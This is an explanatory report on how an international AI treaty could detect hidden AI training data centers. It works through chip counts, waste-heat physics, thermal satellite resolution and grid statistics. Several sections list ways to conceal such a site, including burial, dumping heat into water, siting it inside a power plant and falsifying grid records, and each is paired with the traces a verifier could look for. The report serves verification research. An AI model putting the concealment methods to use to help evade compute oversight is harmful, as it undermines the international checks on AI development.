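# Concealing large AI data centers from power, thermal and satellite detection

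## What a hidden AI data center would have to conceal

A covert data center is a computing site that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement. Such sites are a concern for proposed treaties that would limit the training of the most capable AI systems. Training one of these systems takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months, which is a large enough operation that a treaty can limit it and a rival can hope to check compliance. A verifier, which may be another state or an international body, can count chips, install cameras and ask for records only at sites it knows about.

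Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat checking that states use their declared computers as they claim as a separate task from ruling out hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could do the forbidden work instead. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the limits get stricter. If it fails, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

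Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both chips and buildings, but they favor tracking chips. Very few firms make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could in principle record each one as it leaves the factory. Software also increasingly lets scattered sites train one model together, and a search for a single enormous building would miss them. But a register of new chips does little about the chips that left the factory before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from data compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, that about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have a known owner, while the large facilities in Epoch's catalogue house only 15 percent of the total. The catalogue covers sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so the 15 percent doesn't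 measure what an intelligence service could find, but it does show that a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, and they take that very high number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Daley (2026) describes a similar difficulty in *Proving the Negative*. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Seismologists did not set either number, because it was up to the governments to decide how much of the doubt left by the instruments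 they would accept. Daley also notes that a verifier gets no warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after the violator has finished and copied the model.

No agreement limiting computing power for AI seems to be in force as of early December 2026, so all the research on catching violators concerns a treaty that does not yet exist. The Council of Europe's convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and by September it had only one of the five ratifications it needs, from the European Union, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The United States and China agreed that month to open a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the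 talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A few days later the UN secretary-general asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks by next year, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

### Watching without permission

National technical means are the satellites, signals interception and other sensors that a state uses to check on other states without their cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to any method that works without the suspected state's approval, including whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging evidence, because a satellite image and an insider's account can be wrong for different reasons.

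Whether a method needs cooperation depends partly on how the verifier uses it. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones give a closer view, down to centimetres, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they need access to the airspace, and a state hiding a large site would probably refuse it. They also say that monitoring electricity use needs the utility's help. Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring as a unilateral method because spies could obtain the grid data. Both are right, but a verifier that relies on stolen records cannot count on getting them every year.

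### The parts of a data center and their traces

The chips are the hardest part of the site to see from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that 10,000 of them fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. The traces chips leave are mostly commercial, such as orders, payments, shipments and customs entries. A state could reduce these traces by making its own chips or using older ones, two evasions that Wasil and colleagues list. But domestic production would also be hard to hide. An advanced chip factory is so large and complex that Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret one infeasible today.

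The chips in a training cluster sit close together because the network links between them have limited reach. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a reach of about 3 metres for the copper cables between racks and about 50 metres for the optical links to the nearest layer of switches. A builder who wants an ordinary training cluster therefore has to pack the machines densely, which concentrates the power demand and the heat. Splitting the cluster among several sites reduces this concentration, but the builder then has to hide more sites and the data links between them.

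A hidden data center would have to conceal both its power equipment and its pattern of electricity use. At most data centers, substations, power lines and backup generators stand in the open. Demand is also large and unusually flat, because a cluster in training runs around the clock, while an office building uses far less power at night. A flat load is only a clue, since cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and factories with continuous processes also have one.

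Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat, and the equipment that removes it distinguishes a data center from other buildings better than any other feature. Koopmanschap and Barten use American building statistics to show how this equipment changes with the size of the site. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Cooling towers are found at 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres but only 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of them beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units and has no external features that identify it as a data center.

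A hidden data center would also have to conceal its workers. Large clusters break down constantly, and many repairs are done by hand, such as unplugging and reseating a network part. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. So technicians have to come and go, spare parts have to arrive, and the number of people who could reveal the site keeps growing.

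The table brings together the main traces and ways of observing them, largely from Wasil and colleagues and Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Part of the site | Trace | Means of observation | Does it need the target state's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Cleared land, excavation, a new hall | Satellite photographs; synthetic aperture radar, which makes images at night and through cloud; aircraft | Satellites: no. Aircraft: yes, unless they fly covertly |
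| Chips | Orders, payments, shipments, gaps in the count of chips | Customs data, financial intelligence, chip registers, inspections | Records held abroad: no. Registers and inspections inside the country: yes |
| Power supply | Substations, lines, generators; a large, flat load | Satellite photographs; grid and utility records | Photographs: no. Records: yes, unless spies obtain them |
| Cooling | Towers, chillers, warm surfaces or warm water | Satellite photographs; thermal infrared, from which a satellite estimates surface temperature | No |
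| Network | Fibre routes, data traffic | Signals interception, cyber intelligence | No |
| Staff | Hiring, commuting, maintenance visits, loose talk | Whistleblowers, human intelligence, formal interviews | Whistleblowers and agents: no. Interviews: yes |

A "no" in the last column means only that the verifier can look, and it may still not recognise what it sees. Most of the evasions that Wasil and colleagues list against remote sensing and energy monitoring rely on this. They include putting the site underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, and placing it inside a power plant. Each leaves a trace somewhere else. Digging produces spoil, a water-cooled site needs intakes and outfalls, and a power plant with a data center inside delivers less electricity to its customers than its size would suggest. A verifier who knows about these evasions can look for such traces, though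 they are often harder to check.

### From chips to megawatts

Comparing sites requires one common unit for computing and another for electricity. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), a page on a Google data center in Nebraska, gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents and in calculations per second. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second for each H100-equivalent, in the low-precision 8-bit arithmetic that many AI chips support.

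IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. Facility power, which a utility meter would show, also includes the electricity used for cooling and lost in electrical equipment. Cooling and ventilation have historically taken 25 to 40 percent of the electricity at air-cooled sites on land, according to Teague and colleagues, whereas cooling took only 3 percent in Microsoft's experimental undersea capsule. Ignoring electrical losses, a data center with 10 MW of IT power would therefore have a facility power of 13 to 17 MW in an older air-cooled building on land and just over 10 MW on the seabed.

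Published estimates put the power draw of an H100 at between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts, including the equipment around it. Koopmanschap and Barten round to 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, and Scher and Thiergart give about 130 MW for 100,000. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and network switches. From here on, 1 MW of IT power stands for 1,000 H100-equivalents. This understates the power that H100s themselves need, since at the highest estimate 10 MW would run only about 6,700 of them, but it is more accurate for a site with a mix of newer chips.

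It will not stay close for long, because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, as Epoch's estimates for the Omaha site show. Each ratio below is Epoch's estimate of computing divided by its estimate of IT power. The column for the newest building uses only the capacity that each building adds.

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Per MW, whole site | Per MW, newest building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
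| April 2024 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 510 | 510 |
| November 2024 | 88,000 | 158 MW | 560 | 610 |
| June 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 840 | 1,400 |
| January 2028 (projected) | 503,000 | 316 MW | 1,590 | 3,850 |
| July 2028 (projected) | 904,000 | 395 MW | 2,290 | 5,080 |

At the site's average, 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and would support about 23,000 in July 2028. The increase may be larger for a new site, because the average includes old buildings with old chips. A site that opened in mid-2028 with only the chips that Epoch AI projects for the fifth building would fit about 51,000 into the same 10 MW. The 2028 figures are uncertain, since the land for the fourth and fifth buildings was still empty in May 2026. A violator cut off from the best chips might also have to use older ones, which need more electricity and produce more heat for the same work. Still, even if a method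 can always find any site above 10 MW, the amount of computing that can go undetected in a smaller site grows every year.

How much computing a verifier can safely miss depends on the treaty, because a site that gravely violates a strict limit can be close to harmless under a looser one. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ total calculations. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden 10 MW site has 10,000 H100-equivalents and sustains a third of its theoretical speed. It would pass the strictest limit in under two days, a limit of 10²⁵ in about seventeen days, and the loosest in nearly five years. With 16-bit arithmetic, these times would roughly double.

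### Hidden and merely undeclared

Evidence on whether a large AI data center could stay hidden comes from several kinds of sources. Physics determines how much electricity a site must draw and how much heat it must shed. Satellite archives show what known data centers looked like during construction, and one researcher has tested whether software can pick them out of images. Illegal cryptocurrency mines show what grid operators notice and miss. Existing underground and undersea installations, along with the history of military camouflage, show what builders can disguise. Other evidence comes from the documents and people that any large project involves, calculations of what secrecy costs, and experts' estimates of the probability that a site could stay hidden.

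A large data center that its owner has simply failed to declare may be much easier to find than one designed from the beginning to escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites without concealment are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000. Researchers can test a detection method on data centers whose locations they already know, and count the hits and misses. They have no sample of sites that stayed hidden, so estimates for those have to rely on calculation, analogy with other things that states have tried to hide, and judgement.

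## Calculations of waste heat and its visibility from orbit

Energy is conserved, and chips do no lasting mechanical work and store almost no energy, so almost all of a data center's electricity ends up as heat. A builder trying to hide the site can choose where that heat goes and how thinly to spread it, but cannot get rid of it.

A data center with a facility power of 100 MW has to shed 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts facility power at typically about 1.3 times IT power, so this site has roughly 77 MW of computing equipment, or 77,000 H100-equivalents. If the site burns gas to make its own electricity at 40 percent efficiency, generation releases another 150 MW of heat.

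### Air, water and vapour

The simplest option is to release the heat into the air. Warming a cubic metre of air by 1°C takes about 1,200 joules, so if the air leaves 15°C warmer than it entered, the site needs about 5,500 cubic metres of it every second. At an upward speed of 5 metres a second, the fans need openings totalling about 1,100 square metres. The usual equipment is rows of air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the hall. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, these chillers look like boxes or containers from above, and their grids of small fans are generally distinct only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimetres.

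Water carries far more heat than the same volume of air. A cubic metre absorbs about 4.2 million joules for each kelvin of warming, so removing 100 MW of heat with water discharged to a river or the sea 5 K warmer than at the intake takes about 4.8 cubic metres a second. At 2 metres a second, that flow needs a pipe about 1.75 metres across. The pumps and heat exchangers can sit indoors, but a satellite could still detect the intake, the outfall and the plume of warm water.

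Evaporative cooling needs the least water at any moment, but it consumes that water. Turning a kilogram of water into vapour absorbs about 2.45 million joules, so removing 100 MW of heat evaporates 41 kilograms a second, or about 3,500 tonnes a day. The supply has to be larger than this because operators drain some of the water to stop minerals building up. The water evaporates in cooling towers, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as rectangular clusters with large circular fans, easier to recognise than chillers. In cold, damp weather the towers also give off visible fog. But evaporation cools the tower, and on a hot, dry day the air leaving it can be cooler than the air outside, so a tower that is conspicuous in an ordinary photograph can be faint in a thermal image.

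### What an infrared sensor measures

A thermal infrared sensor measures the radiation that reaches it in a narrow band of wavelengths, not the total heat a site gives off. Software estimates the surface temperature from that radiation using Planck's law, which gives the radiation from a perfect emitter at each temperature. It corrects for the atmosphere and for emissivity, the share of that ideal radiation that a real surface gives off. At 11 micrometres, an error of one percentage point in emissivity shifts the estimated temperature by about 0.7 K. Soil, plants and painted roofs have emissivities close to 1. Bare metal has a much lower emissivity and reflects the cold sky, so a hot steel casing can look cold.

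Satellites use these wavelengths because air is nearly transparent to them. The 5,500 cubic metres of warm air leaving the site each second are therefore almost invisible, and the satellite detects only the surfaces that the air has warmed, such as coils, fan housings and patches of roof. Near room temperature, a surface radiates about 6 more watts per square metre for each extra kelvin. If the warmed surfaces cover 2,000 square metres and are 10 K warmer than their surroundings, they radiate only about 0.12 MW more than the same area of surrounding ground, roughly a thousandth of the heat the site sheds.

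A much smaller source can be far easier to see if it is hot enough. In June 2025, shortly before the bombing of Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, two satellites carrying a sensor called VIIRS detected a heat source about 3 kilometres to the north. The Payne Institute's *Infrared Anomaly Near Fordow* (2025) gives its temperature as 1,200 K and its radiated heat as 2 MW, which a patch of about 17 square metres could emit at that temperature. VIIRS detected it even though the sensor's pixels are hundreds of metres wide and the source emitted only a fiftieth of the 100 MW site's heat. A data center is much harder to see because it releases its heat at temperatures close to those of its surroundings.

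Pixel size removes much of the remaining thermal signal. Each pixel records roughly the average temperature of everything inside it, so a small warm object is harder to distinguish from the ground around it. The table shows the effect for the bank of coolers just described, assuming the bank falls within a single pixel whenever it is small enough to fit.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Share of the pixel that the coolers fill | Rise in the pixel's average |
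|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, a NASA sensor for daily global coverage | 1 km | 0.2% | 0.02 K |
| Landsat, a US government satellite series | 100 m | 20% | 2 K |
| HotSat-2, a commercial satellite | 3.5 m | 100%, in about 160 pixels | 10 K |

If the coolers straddled four Landsat pixels equally, each pixel would warm by only 0.5 K. At 3.5-metre resolution, the coolers show at full contrast and their shape is visible, so an analyst can tell a row of machines from a sunlit yard.

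The sharpest thermal images are also the scarcest, and they come from HotSat-2, a satellite owned by the British company SatVu. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, lost the use of its camera. The National (2026) reported in March that the replacement would launch imminently, and by September Teague and colleagues described it as a working source of day and night images. Each scene covers 16 square kilometres, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so covering a country the size of France once would take about 34,000 scenes. Stanford HAI, a university institute that has evaluated these images for monitoring nuclear sites, estimates that one analyst can review about 100 square kilometres of high-resolution imagery a day. At that rate, one person would need fifteen years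 to review all the scenes. Software can shorten the work, but for now a 3.5-metre thermal satellite is better for checking a suspect building than for finding one.

### Sun, cloud and hot neighbours

Sunlight is the main difficulty in identifying waste heat from orbit. According to the blogger Andy Masley, sunlit buildings and roads are 20 to 35 °C warmer than grass, so at noon a cooler running 10 K above ambient may not stand out on an industrial estate. The contrast is clearest just before dawn, when roofs and paving have lost most of the previous day's heat. Landsat normally passes at about 10:30 in the morning, a poor time for detection. Detection is easier in winter because the sun is weaker and because snow provides an even background on which warm ground shows up as a bare patch.

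Cloud can block the measurement completely. Water droplets and ice crystals absorb infrared radiation from the ground and emit their own, so the sensor records the temperature of the cloud top. The error from thin cloud is harder to notice because part of the signal gets through and the surface looks only slightly too cool, according to *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026). Thermal cameras therefore cannot monitor a site in all weather, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". Synthetic aperture radar works through cloud but does not measure temperature.

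Clouds also lengthen the time between useful images. The two current Landsat satellites together pass over a site every eight days. If clouds hide the ground on 60 percent of those passes, the verifier gets a usable image about every 20 days. That is often enough to see that a building has become warmer, but not to follow a daily cycle.

Many ordinary things are warmer than average, even in a clear night image. *Thermal IR satellite sensor data application for earthquake research in China* (2020) describes a search for unusual warmth on a plain near Beijing. The method masked out water and cloud, assumed an emissivity of 0.98 everywhere, and kept only pixels more than two standard deviations above the average. If temperatures follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of normal pixels pass that test. At Landsat's resolution, an area 100 kilometres on a side would produce about 23,000 false positives.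 A stricter threshold would produce fewer, but would also discard most sources that add only a kelvin or two.

A larger heat source nearby can mask a data center's heat even under clear skies. A nuclear power station that generates 1,000 MW of electricity also releases about 2,000 MW of heat, usually through its cooling water. A 100 MW data center sharing the plant's outfall would add only 5 percent to the heat released there, which an ordinary change in the plant's output could also explain. The verifier would then have to rely on the shortfall in the plant's electricity deliveries.

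### How promising is infrared?

Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers", because computing hardware produces heat that is difficult to mask. They are right about the heat, but a satellite needs a warm surface in view, and a builder trying to hide a site can partly control whether there is one. Their claim is most likely to hold for a site where the building is disguised but the coolers are in the open.

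One widely reported paper seems to suggest that infrared could do much better. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) compared land temperatures before and after thousands of data centers opened outside dense cities, using MODIS data with 500-metre pixels. They found an average rise of about 2 °C at the sites, and 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away. If waste heat caused this, even a coarse sensor could find a data center by the warm ground around it.

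The energy balance rules that out. According to Masley, an outdoor surface in a light breeze loses at least 10 watts per square metre for each degree it warms. Keeping all the land within 4.5 kilometres just 1 °C warmer would therefore take about 640 MW, even if all the heat reached the ground. Judge (2026) notes in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that most sites in the dataset draw around 10 to 20 MW. Judge and Masley both attribute the warming to construction, since roofs and car parks get hotter than the vegetation they replace. Masley calculates that 25,000 square metres of new building and road would warm a 500-metre pixel by 2 °C. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare their sites with other kinds of new building, so they could not separate the effect of construction from that of waste heat. Masley says he cannot explain why the temperature jumps when the data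 centers open rather than during construction. Inaccurate opening dates might be part of the explanation.

A better measurement comes from Uruguay, where journalists at Amenaza Roboto studied a state-owned data center in Pando for an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The site can draw up to 12 MW, though one of its four server rooms was empty when they visited. They compared 32,861 Landsat readings from before construction and after opening, using a nearby post office depot and textile warehouse as controls. After opening, the site was 2.1 °C warmer than its surroundings. The journalists attributed about 0.2 °C of this to a background trend and about 1.6 °C to the loss of vegetation, which left 0.32 °C for the servers and their cooling. The warmth also stayed nearly level out to 150 metres from the building, while at the controls it fell with distance.

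This is good evidence that a satellite can detect the heat of a fairly small data center, but weak evidence that it could find one whose location is unknown. The roof and paving warmed the site about five times as much as the computers did, and any new warehouse's roof and paving would have done the same. The team could isolate the computers' contribution, a third of a degree, because it knew where the building was and when it opened, and had images from years before and after. The study had only two control buildings, and readings from neighbouring pixels on the same day are not independent, so the stated odds of less than one in a billion that chance produced the result are probably too low.

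A data center can emit heat steadily without staying at the same temperature all day, so looking for a constant temperature is not a reliable way to find one. The Pulitzer Center article correctly notes that ordinary surfaces cool after sunset while a data center keeps emitting heat. But an air-cooled chiller has to be warmer than the air to pass heat to it, so its temperature follows the weather. If the air warms from 10 °C at dawn to 22 °C in the afternoon, a cooler that stays 10 K above it warms from 20 °C to 32 °C, before the sun adds any heat. Operators also switch fans on and off, or change to outside air when the weather is cold enough. SatVu has a product to sell, but the physics supports its statement to investors that a data center's thermal signature shifts with workload, grid demand and efficiency.

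The temperature difference between a data center's cooling equipment and the surfaces around it should persist, especially at night. A verifier could image a suspect building on several nights over a few weeks, including a weekend, to see whether the difference ever disappears. It probably would at an office or a single-shift factory. It would persist at other sites that run around the clock, so the test can rule out some suspects but can't show which of the rest are data centers.

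### Where hidden heat comes out

Burial hides the hall from view, but the ground above it conducts heat poorly. Rock conducts about 3 watts per metre per kelvin, so a hall 100 metres down and 30 K warmer than the surface would send up about 1 watt per square metre. Shedding 100 MW that way would take a hall of more than 100 square kilometres. The surrounding rock cannot absorb the heat either. After a year, tunnel walls held 20 K warmer than the original rock would absorb about 5 watts per square metre, so the site would need nearly 20 square kilometres of wall. The heat therefore has to leave through shafts or pipes. If air carries it, the full 5,500 cubic metres a second must leave the ground, which at 10 metres a second requires 550 square metres of outlets and about the same area of intakes. Excavation also leaves traces, but the vents last as long as the site does. A verifier would use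 thermal images from winter nights and ordinary photographs taken after snow to look for openings too large for the mine or depot that supposedly needs them.

Discharging heat into water can remove almost all of a site's thermal trace on land, but it warms the water by an amount that depends on the flow. Once fully mixed, 100 MW warms a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second by 0.24 K, and one carrying 10 by 2.4 K. Close to the pipe the water is still up to 5 K warmer, though on a narrow river a Landsat pixel would include both banks. Teague and colleagues calculated the warming from a site of up to 200 MW spread across the seabed. They divided its heat by the heat capacity of seawater, the speed of the current, the width of the site and the depth of water that mixes. With a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current above about 0.17 metres a second keeps the rise below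 0.3 °C, within natural variation. For 150 MW in a calm lake, they calculated a rise of 0.7 to 2.4 °C. These are averages after mixing, so a single outfall at the shore would make a smaller, warmer patch.

Satellites have tracked large discharges of this kind. Teague and colleagues cite a study that followed the warm plume of a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres. That plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and must release roughly twice as much heat, more than a hundred times the 100 MW in the example. They doubt that HotSat-2 would help, because it lacks the paired infrared channels needed to measure absolute sea temperature. Their doubt is well founded for a diffuse source on the seabed, but it seems too pessimistic for a shore outfall, where the verifier only has to see that one patch is warmer than the water beside it. The intake, pumping station and outfall are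 more durable evidence, as is any water that stays open when the rest of a river or lake freezes. A verifier with access to the water downstream could also measure its temperature directly, even under cloud.

Heat reuse is the only option that gives the heat a legitimate use. Judge mentions it as a way to reduce the warming around data centers, and it would also shrink the thermal trace of a hidden one. If an average home needs 12 megawatt-hours of heat a year, 100 MW could supply about 73,000 homes, and the warmth would leave through their walls and windows. But homes need little heat in summer, while a training cluster produces the same amount all year, so the site would still need coolers to shed most of its heat for months. Most heating networks also run hotter than the water leaving a server hall, so heat pumps would have to raise the temperature, which uses more electricity. Heat reuse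 would also leave new traces, namely pipes, pumping stations and a town that buys much less fuel than its heating requires. A verifier could compare fuel deliveries with the heat sold, check in winter whether the town's boiler chimneys are cold, and look in summer for cooling equipment that has just started running.

Spreading the exhaust lowers its temperature but not the amount of heat. Air that leaves only 3 K above its surroundings instead of 15 K has to flow five times as fast or through five times the area, about 27,600 cubic metres every second. In either case, the ground nearby would not warm enough to reveal the site. Masley estimates that on a nearly windless day 2 to 5 percent of a 100 MW site's heat reaches the ground within 1.6 kilometres, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C. The coolers themselves would be less warm, but the site would need a much larger area of fans and ducts,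 which a verifier would look for in ordinary photographs rather than thermal ones. Epoch AI already estimates the power of known sites by measuring the chillers and cooling towers visible from above, and a site with enough fans to keep its exhaust this cool would have more visible equipment to measure.

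## Calculations of electricity demand and the accuracy of grid statistics

A data center turns the electricity it uses into heat, and someone has to generate and deliver that electricity. A covert site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 130 MW, of which about 100 MW would power the IT equipment. How conspicuous this load is depends on where the verifier measures it. It is about 0.01% of the electricity demand in China's national statistics, but on a single power line it would be as large as a city's load.

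### National totals

Over a full year, a constant load of 130 MW uses 1.14 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) and 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh. China generated 10,575 TWh in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The American total in the table is a round number, consistent with the report in Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) that China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The last two rows are illustrative. Britain and Spain each generate a little under 300 TWh a year, and a small or poor country might generate 25 TWh.

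| State | Yearly generation | Share taken by a 130 MW site | Share taken by a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,575 TWh | 0.011% | 0.083% |
| United States | about 4,400 TWh | 0.026% | 0.20% |
| Mid-sized state | 300 TWh | 0.38% | 2.9% |
| Small state | 25 TWh | 4.6% | 35% |

China's larger producers generated 26.64 TWh a day in early 2026, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production from January to February 2026*. A 130 MW site would use about as much electricity in a year as these producers generate in an hour.

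The statistics are not nearly accurate enough to show a difference that small. China's monthly figures count only industrial companies above a certain size, and for 2025 they add up to 9,716 TWh (Sxcoal, *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS*), which is 859 TWh below the full total. Small producers, such as owners of rooftop solar panels, probably account for most of the gap, so it is a difference in coverage rather than a mistake. But an outsider who follows the monthly figures misses as much electricity as 750 sites of 130 MW, or nearly 100 sites of 1 GW, would use in a year. Xinhua rounds China's consumption to 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours, so the true figure could be up to 50 TWh higher or lower, which is the yearly use of 44 sites of 130 MW.

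Fuel statistics have contained larger errors. In 2015 China raised its figures for past coal use after a national economic census. The increase for 2000 to 2013 was as much as 14 percent in energy terms, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015). Space Daily's *China raises coal use figure by hundreds of millions of tonnes* reported that the 2012 figure rose from 3.53 to 4.12 billion tonnes. A coal plant that burns 0.45 kilograms per kilowatt-hour needs about 510,000 tonnes a year to supply 130 MW, so the coal added to the 2012 figure could supply more than 1,100 sites of that size for a year.

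According to the International Energy Agency's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*, the old accounts already contained coal that statisticians could not assign to any user, and the new ones assigned most of it to industry. NRDC, an American environmental group, notes that the same revision cut the power sector's cumulative coal use by 6.3 percent. The correction should therefore not be read as hidden power generation. Errors of this size can evidently last for years and run in either direction.

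Grids commonly lose around 5 percent of their electricity in lines and transformers. Utilities do not measure this loss directly but calculate it by subtracting metered sales from generation, so the figure also covers theft and unmetered customers, often including illegal cryptocurrency mines. In the mid-sized state, an unmetered 130 MW site would raise the apparent loss from 5 to 5.4 percent, an increase that a hot summer might also cause. A 1 GW site would raise it to 7.9 percent, which is large enough to need an explanation.

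The state that runs the covert site also compiles the statistics, so it could bill the electricity to a fictitious factory or leave both the site and its power plant out of the accounts. The verifier therefore needs its own estimate, perhaps from counting power plants in satellite images and tracking fuel imports. That estimate would probably be off by several percent. Wasil and colleagues suggest learning from economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and concluded that the growth figures might be exaggerated. Those economists were looking for a discrepancy across an entire economy. A similar comparison might reveal a 1 GW site in a small state, where it would use about a third as much electricity as the whole country generates, but not in China or the United States.

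### The region and the substation

A new load is easier to detect in the demand of a smaller area. Suppose a region's demand falls to 10,000 MW each night, give or take 300 MW depending on the weather. A new load of 130 MW can't be distinguished from this variation on any one night. Over 100 nights, the random error in the average falls to about 30 MW if the nights are independent, and a sudden rise of 130 MW becomes clear. In practice, a cold spell can affect demand for a week, so the verifier would need a longer record. Ordinary growth in demand is a bigger problem. At 5 percent a year, it adds 500 MW, and a data center that fills its halls over many months looks like part of that growth. A load of 1 GW would be a tenth of the region's night demand and much harder to explain.

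Even 130 MW is a very large load for a single substation. Scher and Thiergart compare the 6 MW that 5,000 H100s need to the use of about 5,500 American homes. At that ratio, 130 MW would power about 120,000 homes, and 1 GW more than 900,000.

A load of this size also needs a high-voltage connection and large transformers to bring the voltage down. In an ordinary three-phase supply, the current in each wire is the power divided by the voltage and by the square root of 3. At 10 kilovolts, a common voltage for local lines, 130 MW would need 7,500 amperes, many times what such a line can carry. At 110 kilovolts, it needs about 680 amperes. The builder can put the transformers indoors and bury the last stretch of cable, but that means digging a trench, and the cable still has to join the grid at a substation where an analyst can look for new equipment.

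The daily pattern of demand is another clue. If a substation supplies 60 MW in the evening and 30 MW at night, a data center drawing a constant 20 MW raises those figures to 80 and 50, so the night load goes from half of the peak to more than 60 percent of it. The change is larger on public holidays, when offices and many factories close. An analyst with a few years of hourly readings could see roughly when the new load arrived and how large it was, even without a meter on the site.

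Many legitimate customers have a similar load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which they think is probably too low. They also count 137 American cryptocurrency mines, which total 10,275 MW and average 75 MW each, along with smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. At 1 MW, the list also includes hospitals, hotels and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. A verifier could check every suspect with a flat load of 130 MW one by one, but there are too many to do this at 1 MW.

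Training can also produce rapid swings in power use that most of these other loads lack. The chips in a cluster calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, often within seconds. When a fault stops the run, most of the load can disappear at once. A billing meter that averages over 15 minutes would miss the swings, so the verifier would need a fast recorder on the same part of the grid. The operator could smooth the load by installing batteries or by wasting electricity on useless calculations in idle chips.

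Even a clear rhythm would only be a reason to look more closely. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed power readings from inside a data center cannot yet reliably show what its computers are doing. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about such methods where inspectors can also see some of the code, but inspectors would not have that access at a covert site.

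### Who holds the records

Utilities meter each large customer, and grid operators monitor power flow through major substations almost continuously. National statistical offices need only totals. Some grid operators publish hourly demand by region, but individual customers' use is usually confidential.

Site-level figures are scarce even where nobody is trying to deceive a treaty partner. According to FlowingData (2025), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, concluded that technology companies, utilities and hardware makers disclose too little for reasonable projections of AI's energy demand. They suggested that companies could share anonymized data without revealing trade secrets. Such data might help planners forecast demand, but a verifier could not use it to identify which building to inspect.

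Wasil and colleagues suggest that, besides having spies steal the data, a verifier could collect it with its own measuring devices. The current in a power line creates a magnetic field, so a nearby sensor can track changes in the load without touching the wire. But someone has to place the sensor there, and it covers only one line, whereas stolen control-room data would cover the whole network.

A state that expected such a theft could falsify the data, but the recorded power entering a substation would still have to equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses. An operator who deletes one customer from the data therefore has to alter the readings on the lines that supply it, back to the generators. A verifier with even a few independent measurements could look for places where the figures don't add up.

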